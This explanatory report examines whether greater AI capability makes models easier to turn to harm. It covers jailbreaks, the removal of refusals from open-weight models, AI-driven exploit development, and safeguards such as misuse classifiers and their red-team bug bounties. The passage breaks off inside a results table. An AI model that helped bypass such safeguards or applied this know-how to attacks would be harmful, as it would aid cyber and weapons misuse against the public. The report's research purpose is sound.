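# Dual-use AI: does greater capability make systems easier or harder to turn to harm?

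## What dual use means in AI, and how ease of repurposing can be measured

A technology is dual-use when the same abilities serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In artificial intelligence (AI), people apply the term mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which respond to written requests with text or computer code and increasingly carry out whole tasks. A model that can find a flaw in a program helps both the engineer who wants to repair it and the intruder who wants to exploit it. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether such systems become easier to turn to harm as they grow more capable, or whether better design and limits on use offset the added capability. Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from using "easier" for several different quantities.

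### From export lists to general-purpose models

The term has an older and narrower meaning in export control, where a dual-use item is a civil product with military applications. The European Union adopted its first laws on exporting such items in 1994, according to SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the official summary of the current regulation, lists nuclear materials, electronics, computers, sensors and lasers among the goods that need authorisation. Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, a Luxembourg government page, gives plainer examples, including computers of a certain capacity, which can be used in making missiles, and naturally occurring viruses such as Ebola.

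In the life sciences, "dual use" took on a wider sense, which separates beneficial from harmful uses, whoever the user is, rather than civilian from military ones. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) discusses this sense alongside the older one. One of its examples is work published in 2012 on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Scientists altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between mammals, and defended the work as essential to public health. Critics replied that the scientists had created a grave new risk in the pursuit of knowledge.

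Writing on AI mostly uses this second sense, and uses it loosely. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability, so it relied on a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. The order's description covered models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that enable powerful cyberattacks.

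An obvious objection to the wide sense of dual use is that it covers nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis raise this objection themselves, using the example of kitchen knives. These are a household necessity and are also used in at least half of knife crimes, but nobody would hold the manufacturers responsible. They suggest also requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. This condition would exclude most of what a chatbot does, leaving chiefly help with weapons and cyberattacks.

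*Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language technology, defines the term differently again, as the malicious reuse of work that its makers developed without harmful intent. This definition describes an act, whereas dual use ordinarily refers to a property of a technology. This report calls the act repurposing, which means turning a system built or released for acceptable uses to a harmful one. A model can be highly dual use and still be hard to repurpose.

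General-purpose models make the dual-use problem worse because nobody can list their uses in advance. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, observe that such models reduce the data and expertise needed to build new applications, whether harmful or beneficial. Export rules handle such models poorly. In 2020 the US Department of Commerce restricted the export of software for automated analysis of geospatial images, but only programs that met four specific technical criteria. A general-purpose image model falls outside the rule, yet Henderson and colleagues point to a demonstration in which someone adapted one to satellite images using only open-source software. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that as models become common and easy to use, the potential for both accidental and deliberate misuse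 grows.

In computer security, defensive and harmful uses can be very similar. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) splits work on a software vulnerability into three phases and illustrates them with an old flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Analysis explains the flaw, which is that poor error handling lets the program write outside the memory set aside for it. A proof of concept is a small input that makes PHP crash, which shows that the flaw is real. An exploit gives the attacker control of the server. Defenders need the analysis, and they often need the proof of concept to check that a repair works, but an attacker may send a model exactly the same request.

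### Weights, safeguards and release

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to adapt a model to a task such as legal drafting and to shape its behaviour, for example by training it to decline some requests, which is called refusal. Because refusal is encoded in the weights, more fine-tuning can weaken or remove it.

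A misuse classifier is an AI system, separate from the model, that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as harmful. It runs on the computers of whoever operates the service. Refusals and classifiers are both safeguards, meaning measures that stop or hinder harmful use of a system that is capable of it. Leaving hazardous texts out of the training data instead reduces the capability itself.

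A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one field of misuse. Safeguards can also fail by blocking legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. Some developers try to reduce over-refusal through trusted access, which gives vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions.

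How much this matters depends on how the developer releases the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with their data and code. For misuse, the important division is in the middle of that range, between hosted and open-weight models. Users reach a hosted model only through its developer's or provider's servers, so the company can watch for abuse, repair a classifier or close an account. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. Its users can leave out the classifier and train away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues also give weight to the benefits of open-weight models, which poorer institutions can study and adapt and which let users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

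### Capability, cost and reach

The question "is this system easy to turn to harm?" conflates three quantities. Capability is what a system can do when it is unrestricted and used well. Effort is the time, money and skill a malicious user needs to get that performance from it. Reach is the number of people in a position to try. A company that trains a stronger model and keeps it internal raises capability but barely changes reach. If a competitor later publishes the weights of an equally capable model, frontier capability does not change, but reach grows enormously and the effort required probably falls sharply.

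Measuring capability alone also overstates what a model contributes, since people already had textbooks and search engines. A better measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with other available means, such as the internet alone. A model may answer every question in a virology examination and still give little uplift to someone who already has the textbook or lacks the laboratory skill to act on the answers.

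How hard a model is to repurpose depends on who is trying. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore proposes setting the attacker's skill, budget and time before a misuse test begins. A test that models a novice might try only prompt-based jailbreaks, whereas one that models an expert could include fine-tuning. If the test ends before its attacker has had time to become effective, the model will look safer than it is. Henderson and colleagues want technical protections to make adapting a public model to a harmful task require so much data and computing that an adversary would rather start from scratch.

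Timm and colleagues measure ease of repurposing by estimating how much money an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. Among leading models in July 2026, their estimates varied more than a hundredfold. An attacker stopped by one model can try another, so the risk to society depends on the lowest cost among all models capable enough for the attacker's purpose, which an average across developers would hide.

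An attacker still has work to do after a model answers, and the amount can differ greatly between answers that look equally technical. Saebo and colleagues asked three security experts to rate each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that needed less work to become a working attack. They then checked the ratings by having two models write exploits with and without the proof of concept. On tasks rated 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 15 of 27 cases without it and 26 with it. On tasks rated 3, its gain was smaller, from 14 of 24 to 17, though MiMo V2.6 Pro went from 11 to 18 on those tasks.

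Reach changes mostly with time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones, and Bengio and colleagues estimate the lag at under a year. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability first appearing and its becoming cheaply available to malicious actors. It can differ from the lag between open-weight and proprietary models. Large models need expensive hardware to run, which can lengthen the buffer, while an easily jailbroken hosted model can end it before anyone publishes weights.

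### A formula for effective dangerous capability

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine capability and one part of cost in a single number, which they call effective dangerous capability:

E = A × C

Here A is the model's accuracy on hazardous subject matter, and C is the share of harmful requests it complies with. Both range from 0 to 1. To measure A, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question is harmless on its own, so models seldom refuse to answer. The researchers also took whichever option the model rated most probable as its answer, so even a refusal would not affect the score. To measure C, they had one AI model generate harmful requests and a second discard those it classed as safe, which left 1,111. A third AI system then judged whether each reply complied.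 The researchers would have preferred a single test of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of none, and publishing one could itself be a security risk.

Suppose a developer replaces an old model (A₁, C₁) with a more accurate one (A₂, C₂). Effective dangerous capability falls only if A₂C₂ < A₁C₁, which is the same as

C₂ / C₁ < A₁ / A₂

If accuracy grows by some factor, the developer must divide compliance by more than that factor. For small changes the percentages nearly match, so a 2% rise in accuracy calls for a fall in compliance of about 2%, but they diverge for large changes, where it is safer to work with the factors.

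Suppose a small model scores 0.4 for accuracy and a large one 0.7. Suppose also that each complies with 5% of harmful requests with its safeguards in place and 95% after someone removes them.

| Invented example | A | E with safeguards (C = 0.05) | E without safeguards (C = 0.95) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Large model | 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.665 | 0.63 |

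The last column is the safety gap: the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. In the example it grows with the model although the safeguards are exactly as good, simply because there is more behind them. (Dombrowski and colleagues found a gap that widened with size in two real families of open-weight models, Llama and Qwen.)

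With safeguards in place, the large model is no worse than the small one if its compliance rate, C, satisfies 0.7 × C ≤ 0.02, so C can be at most about 2.9%. The developer therefore has to cut compliance from 5% to 2.9%, a reduction of about 43%, to cancel a 75% rise in accuracy. Without safeguards, the limit is 0.38 / 0.7, or about 54%. A large model stripped of its refusals would still have to decline nearly half of all harmful requests to stay within that limit, which seems unlikely.

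### Where the formula misleads

Some of the formula's problems come from A. Guessing alone scores 0.25 on a question with four options. If we subtract that and rescale, the small model's 0.4 becomes 0.2 and the large model's 0.7 becomes 0.6. The large model's score is then three times the small model's, instead of 1.75 times, and the break-even compliance rate drops from 2.9% to about 1.7%. Accuracy also can't exceed 1, so a model at 0.7 can improve its score by a factor of 1.43 at most, however much more it learns to do in the world. The formula will therefore tend to understate growth in capability among the strongest models.

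Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge as a weakness that they measure A and C on different questions. A model may do better on the harmless test items than on the dangerous requests it agrees to answer, which would make the product of A and C too high. Saebo and colleagues avoid this by recording compliance and success on the same security tasks. For 401 of their 1,290 task phases, they could check mechanically whether the model's work was correct.

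A product also hides the values of its factors. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, compute a similar product, the compliance rate times the average severity of the answers given, but they report both factors alongside it and score knowledge and defence separately. Suppose one invented model complies with 2% of requests at a severity of 80 out of 100, and another complies with 16% at a severity of 10. Both score 1.6, but a patient attacker would much prefer the first. Separating knowledge from defence also matters in practice, since some of the twelve commercial models that Jin and colleagues tested had comparable knowledge but differed markedly in how well they resisted persistent questioning.

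The most serious flaw in using C to settle a dispute about attackers is that it averages over requests, most of which are not very cunning. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time. If a model instead always complies with the same 5% of requests and never with the rest, repeating a request doesn't help, and the average cannot distinguish the two cases. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

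A universal jailbreak is even worse because it works for everyone who has it. If the large model's developer cut compliance to 2%, E would fall to 0.014 and the model would look safer than the small one. A universal jailbreak that raised C to 0.95 would bring E back up to 0.665 for all its users. E should therefore be reported with a second figure, the least effort or money an attacker needs to get high compliance. The formula also leaves out reach and uplift.

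People who study the question hold three main positions, each emphasizing different quantities. The first is that more capable systems are easier to turn to harm, because anyone who gets around the restrictions now gets more powerful help. The second is that better design and restrictions can offset the danger, provided developers reduce systems' compliance with harmful requests and increase the effort an attack requires faster than capability grows. The third is that capability alone does not decide the matter, because harm also depends on who can use a system, what they could already do without it, and what obstacles remain between getting an answer and carrying out an attack.

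## The case that more capable systems are easier to turn to harm

Four independent arguments support the view that greater capability makes AI systems easier to turn to harm. First, the abilities that developers want are largely the abilities that attackers want. Second, misuse takes less effort as models become more general. Third, it also takes less effort as models take over work that used to need an expert. Fourth, people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its developer has tested and released it. These arguments describe what an attacker gains by getting past a model's safeguards, or by using a model that has none, and they do not assume that safeguards fail.

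### The same skills serve both ends

Fixing a flaw in a program and exploiting it begin with the same analysis, so a developer who makes a model better at that analysis cannot choose whether people will use the improvement for repair or attack.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, a developer can't avoid the hazardous skill by declining to teach it, and would have to hold back the model's programming ability as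 a whole.

The overlap between defensive and offensive skill is not perfect. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 therefore gave defenders most of what they needed and attackers rather less, but the next model ended that gap. Anyone who hopes to keep the two skills apart has to explain why the next such gap would last longer.

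Attackers also repurpose the tools that people build around models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen attackers use AI attack software designed for red teaming, the mock attacks that organisations commission to find their own weaknesses.

A tool can be very easy to misuse and still do more good than harm, so whether attackers or defenders gain more from the shared skills is a separate question. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more eventually. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software masses of odd input until something crashes. When fuzzers appeared, people worried that they would help attackers, and they did, but defenders now depend on them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that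 Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks AI favours attackers for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. Both views may be right, but about different periods.

### A general model leaves less to adapt

One of the best-known cases of AI repurposing comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company whose model proposed new molecules and scored them, marking down those it predicted to be toxic. Before an arms-control conference in 2021, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the company wondered what would happen if the score rewarded toxicity instead, so they tried it. In under six hours, the model generated about 40,000 molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, these included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new, potentially toxic substances. The team published the result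 in 2022 as a warning.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, treats the case as evidence of how easily the team redirected the model and how much the search produced, but not of how toxic the molecules were. The security scholar Margaret Kosal, quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, points out that making such compounds and handling them safely takes sophisticated expertise and materials, and that new compounds are even harder because nobody has studied their properties.

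The people in this case were specialists working with their own model, though it is sometimes cited as though anyone could have done the same. They knew how the model scored molecules, had the data, and could read the output. The change took them a little programming, and Urbina remarked that it felt no different from their normal work. An outsider would first have had to obtain or build such a model, and then work out what to change.

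A general-purpose model removes much of that work. The drug-discovery model's purpose was set by the scoring in its software, so somebody had to alter the software to change it. Users of a general-purpose model set the purpose in their request. The same system can draft a contract and then look for flaws in a program without retraining.

Such models can also build the specialist tools they lack. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. One test asks an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out a series of steps using software tools) to reproduce a biological AI tool from the scientific papers describing it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives scores of 77.9% to 106.6% across the tasks, with some of the agent's versions outperforming the published originals. Those scores come from an unreleased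 variant without biological safeguards. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a survey for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), likewise finds that coding agents have lowered the barriers to computational biology.

The user of a general model still has to describe the goal clearly and understand enough to catch mistakes, though better models make fewer of them. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, asked agents to design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that laboratories use in genetic engineering. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the agents could find the right sequences in online databases from high-level instructions alone, but they struggled to complete a design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order.

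### Instructions in place of expertise

Expertise has long limited who could carry out a serious attack. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to search overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit by the next morning. Engineers at a leading AI company don't represent the general public, but these engineers lacked the specific skill that the task used to require.

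Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) report the cost of that skill in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. When a company releases a software patch, the patch shows where the flaw was, and anyone who can work backwards from it can attack machines that have not yet installed it. This used to be slow, specialised work. Of 25 such flaws that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the patches for 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows. It was the only model tested that produced any working attacks. It produced eight, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 apiece.

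Xiao and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack now requires only a few thousand dollars and access to a model. That is true only of exploit development. Security researchers had prepared the files and built the test environment, and a real attacker would still need to choose targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. But exploit development was the step that most depended on scarce experts.

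Agents make misuse easier still, because the user no longer has to plan the steps. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical", the level above "High", if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch.

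The formula for effective dangerous capability does not account for this change. Two models may answer the same questions equally well and comply equally often, even though one only gives its user advice and the other carries out the task.

### More from the same model after release

A developer tests a model before release and chooses its safeguards partly on the results. After release, other people improve what the model can do without changing its weights. They write scaffolds, software that gives the model tools, breaks its task into parts and feeds the results back to it.

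On a public set of software engineering problems, AISI found that the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold in late 2024, when the difference was largest. Historically, a newly released model with a minimal scaffold performed worse than the best agent built on the previous generation. AISI also spent two weeks improving its own scaffold for cyber tasks, which raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold needed only about 13% as many tokens (the fragments of text by which developers measure and charge for a model's work) to reach a 25% success rate, so the same result cost roughly an eighth as much.

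An attacker can sometimes spend more on tokens than evaluators do. AISI allows a model 2.5 million tokens per task in its long-run comparisons, and has allowed up to 100 million in simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that performance would probably have kept improving beyond 100 million tokens. A test on a fixed budget therefore gives a lower bound on a model's capability, and someone with more money or a better scaffold may achieve much more with the same model.

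This argument is weaker than the other three. By late 2025 AISI saw the performance gap between minimal and elaborate scaffolds closing, but could not tell whether scaffolds had begun to matter less or the test had become too easy to show a difference. The argument also applies mainly to open-weight models, because the developer of a hosted model can strengthen its safeguards as new scaffolds appear.

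### How fast hazardous capability is growing

All four arguments matter more the faster capability rises, and the longest series of measurements of that rise concerns cyberattacks. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds with a given probability, called the model's time horizon. In early 2023 the best models could complete tasks of under ten minutes half the time, and by mid-2025 they could complete tasks of over an hour at the same rate. In late 2023 they succeeded at fewer than 9% of the tasks AISI considers suitable for an apprentice. Two years later they succeeded at half of them, and one model had completed a task that would normally need an expert with more than ten years' experience.

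If a time horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year, so modest differences in T soon produce large differences in the horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a separate estimate by the firm Lyptus Research. AISI has calculated a comparable figure for general software work using data from METR, a research non-profit.

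| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research's cyber tasks, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024, made in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

These estimates are less precise than they look. AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Still, leaving out any one model changes AISI's figure of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0. Mythos Preview and another model, GPT-5.5, later exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks could no longer measure the full extent of its ability.

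AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into and take over step by step. In April 2026 it found that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks (Help Net Security, *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*). It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which follows many cyber defence best practices and has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect what a member of the public could get from them (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

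Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the "Elite" class, so there is still room for scores to rise.

Models passed the experts earlier in biology and chemistry. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject, and people with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61% against the biologists' 38%.

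The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. In SecureBio's testing, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, nearly three times the expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio had access to a version with the misuse classifiers disabled and left refused questions out of the score, so this too measures capability. The score was only about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, and the newer model did worse on two other biology tests. Biology scores now look high and uneven, without the steep climb of the cyber results. Matching the experts is also no longer unusual. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that an open model made for programming roughly matched them on the virology test, though it did no better than other open models.

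### "The information was already public"

The common objection that language models give attackers little uplift, because they learned from public text, is partly right. The NCSC has observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but it stresses that none of the weaknesses involved are new and that the agents' tools offer nothing the typical attacker did not already have. AI added speed, scale and persistence, at lower cost.

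But attackers often already had the information they needed. In the Windows test, Xiao and colleagues gave the model only what any attacker could have had on the day Microsoft published its patches. In a sense, the flaws had been public all along, but most people couldn't exploit them.

Laboratory work is similar. Published methods cover experiments that go to plan, so beginners get stuck when something goes wrong. AISI therefore wrote separate questions about common experimental failures. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions. A model first beat them in mid-2024, every leading model did so by late 2025, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. Beginners needed a colleague in the lab to help with problems they could see, such as a contaminated dish, until mid-2025, when models also overtook experts on questions that included photographs.

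Models also bring scattered information together. A working method may depend on details from a dozen papers written for specialists. A model can turn these into instructions at the reader's level within seconds, which would take an expert several hours. In one AISI trial, people without a scientific background were much more likely to write a workable method with a model than with the internet alone. So the objection holds for someone who lacks only a fact, but it is much weaker for someone who has the facts and can't make them work.

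### Test scores and real ability

The other common objection is that test results may not carry over to real attacks. AISI's shorter cyber tasks cover only some of the skills an intruder needs, and its earlier cyber ranges had no active defenders. The gap between tests and attacks is wider in biology because someone has to do the physical work, and NTI's scan still counts the step from computation to the laboratory as a significant constraint. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, that many biology questions no longer distinguish one model from another.

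Yet Ellison and colleagues also found that the recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real risk. Not all the evidence comes from tests. Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in software that people use every day. AISI had a selection of AI-written methods carried out in a laboratory and confirmed that they were feasible, though this does not show that a novice could follow them. Cyber scores are the better guide to real ability because a computer can check within minutes whether an attack on a program succeeded. They have also risen fastest.

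## The case that better design and restrictions can offset the danger

Many of the highest scores in cyber and biology tests come from models running without their usual safeguards. Supporters of restrictions can accept those scores because the public does not get those versions of the models. They argue that developers can design a model's abilities separately from the help it gives a particular person, and that developers get better at this as models improve.

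In May 2026 OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.5 model for security specialists. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained this version mainly to be more permissive than the ordinary one and did not intend it to be much more capable. Security specialists can therefore get more help than ordinary users from a model with about the same abilities.

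Imperfect restrictions can still offset a rise in capability if they reduce compliance with harmful requests by a larger factor than the model's accuracy grows. Supporters think good safeguards can reduce compliance by much more than that.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey that Isabella Duan and colleagues published in August 2026, covers five practices that developers use to keep non-state actors from using AI for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Developers change the model itself by filtering its training data and by training it further afterwards. Once people are using the model, developers monitor it and control who has access. They also test models before release, which helps them set the release conditions and design the other safeguards.

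### Leaving hazardous material out

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers can filter this text before training by deciding which subjects are hazardous and removing documents about them. The resulting model knows less about those subjects, so a jailbreak can extract less from it.

According to *Position* (2026), a model cannot produce information that was filtered out of its initial training data unless someone adds it through later training or supplies it as context. Undoing the filter completely means training a new model from scratch, which only well-resourced groups can do. The paper also warns that censors could use the same techniques.

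A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its context. A user can paste a scientific paper into a conversation, and an agent with a search tool may find the paper itself. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for. It also works better for some subjects than others. A developer can delete documents about enhancing viruses, but Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software came from general programming ability, which isn't confined to a small set of documents.

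*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes filtering training data as potentially powerful but warns that experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Methods that trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples could help developers choose what to delete. Early experiments suggest that filtering can remove harmful capabilities and keep benign ones, though AISI considers it unclear how precisely it can do this.

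Developers can also try to remove specific knowledge from a model after training, a technique called unlearning. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups unlearning with filtering because both limit what the model can do rather than making it refuse requests.

### Training a model to decline

In ordinary refusal training, a developer shows the model many harmful requests paired with suitable refusals and adjusts the model's weights until it refuses similar requests. The model may learn this too superficially, so that it refuses a request in its usual form but complies when the same request takes an unfamiliar form.

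OpenAI developed a method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the steps. The developer collects harmless and harmful requests, sorts them into safety categories and writes a policy for each category. A capable model receives each request with the relevant policy and writes its reasoning and an answer. The developer then removes the policy, uses another model to discard poor examples, and trains the target model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. Because these examples no longer include the policy, the target model has to learn which rule applies and how to apply it. Developers often add a further round of training that rewards safer answers.

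*STAR-1* (2025) sets out eight safety categories, each with an objective and rules for responding. For example, a request for a deceptive email to steal someone's banking details falls under privacy and personal data. A model generates reasoning from the policy for that category before it writes the answer.

Pathmanathan and Huang used this method to train six smaller open models, with several reasoning models as teachers. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but kept some of their original unsafe behaviour. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time. Whether a model complied therefore depended partly on chance, so a user who was refused could sometimes get an unsafe answer by asking again.

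The unsafe answers also resembled the original model's internal activity more closely than the safe ones did. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to pick the least similar of eight answers, which cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests. This method also lowered scores on two tests of general ability by about 8% and 11%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

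### Checking requests and answers from outside

A misuse classifier can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

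In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) turn the list into training examples. They have a model without refusal training write requests on subjects from both parts of the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. They vary these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known types of jailbreak, and they also have a model generate new attacks. To reduce over-refusal, they mix in harmless requests and answers collected from contractors. Finally, they fine-tune two language models on the labelled examples, one to classify requests and the other answers.

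One classifier checks each request and blocks it or lets it through. A second checks the answer as the model produces it. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users therefore don't have to wait for a check of the whole text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

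The first large test used a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, but no reported jailbreak extracted answers to all ten questions. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

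Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, with a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. In automated tests with thousands of jailbreak attempts on chemical-weapons questions, 86% succeeded against the model's refusal training alone, and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. When the researchers applied the same method to the wider list of weapons, they estimated that it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic. The low refusal rate therefore comes from a different system than the one that went thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak.

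When compliance falls from 86% to 4.4%, it drops by a factor of almost 20. No rise in accuracy could offset that in the formula for effective dangerous capability. A model with an accuracy of 0.4, for example, can improve it by a factor of 2.5 at most. However, the comparison depends on how representative the sample of attacks is, and a single universal jailbreak would invalidate it.

### The later version

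Further attacks exposed weaknesses in the first design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, found one universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes.

The researchers first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look innocent on its own. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then split the work into two stages, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Since the first stage doesn't refuse requests, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

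In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model produces anyway while it writes. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues work through, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the two scores:

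final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In the tests of all four designs, a vulnerability counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Added computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
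|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
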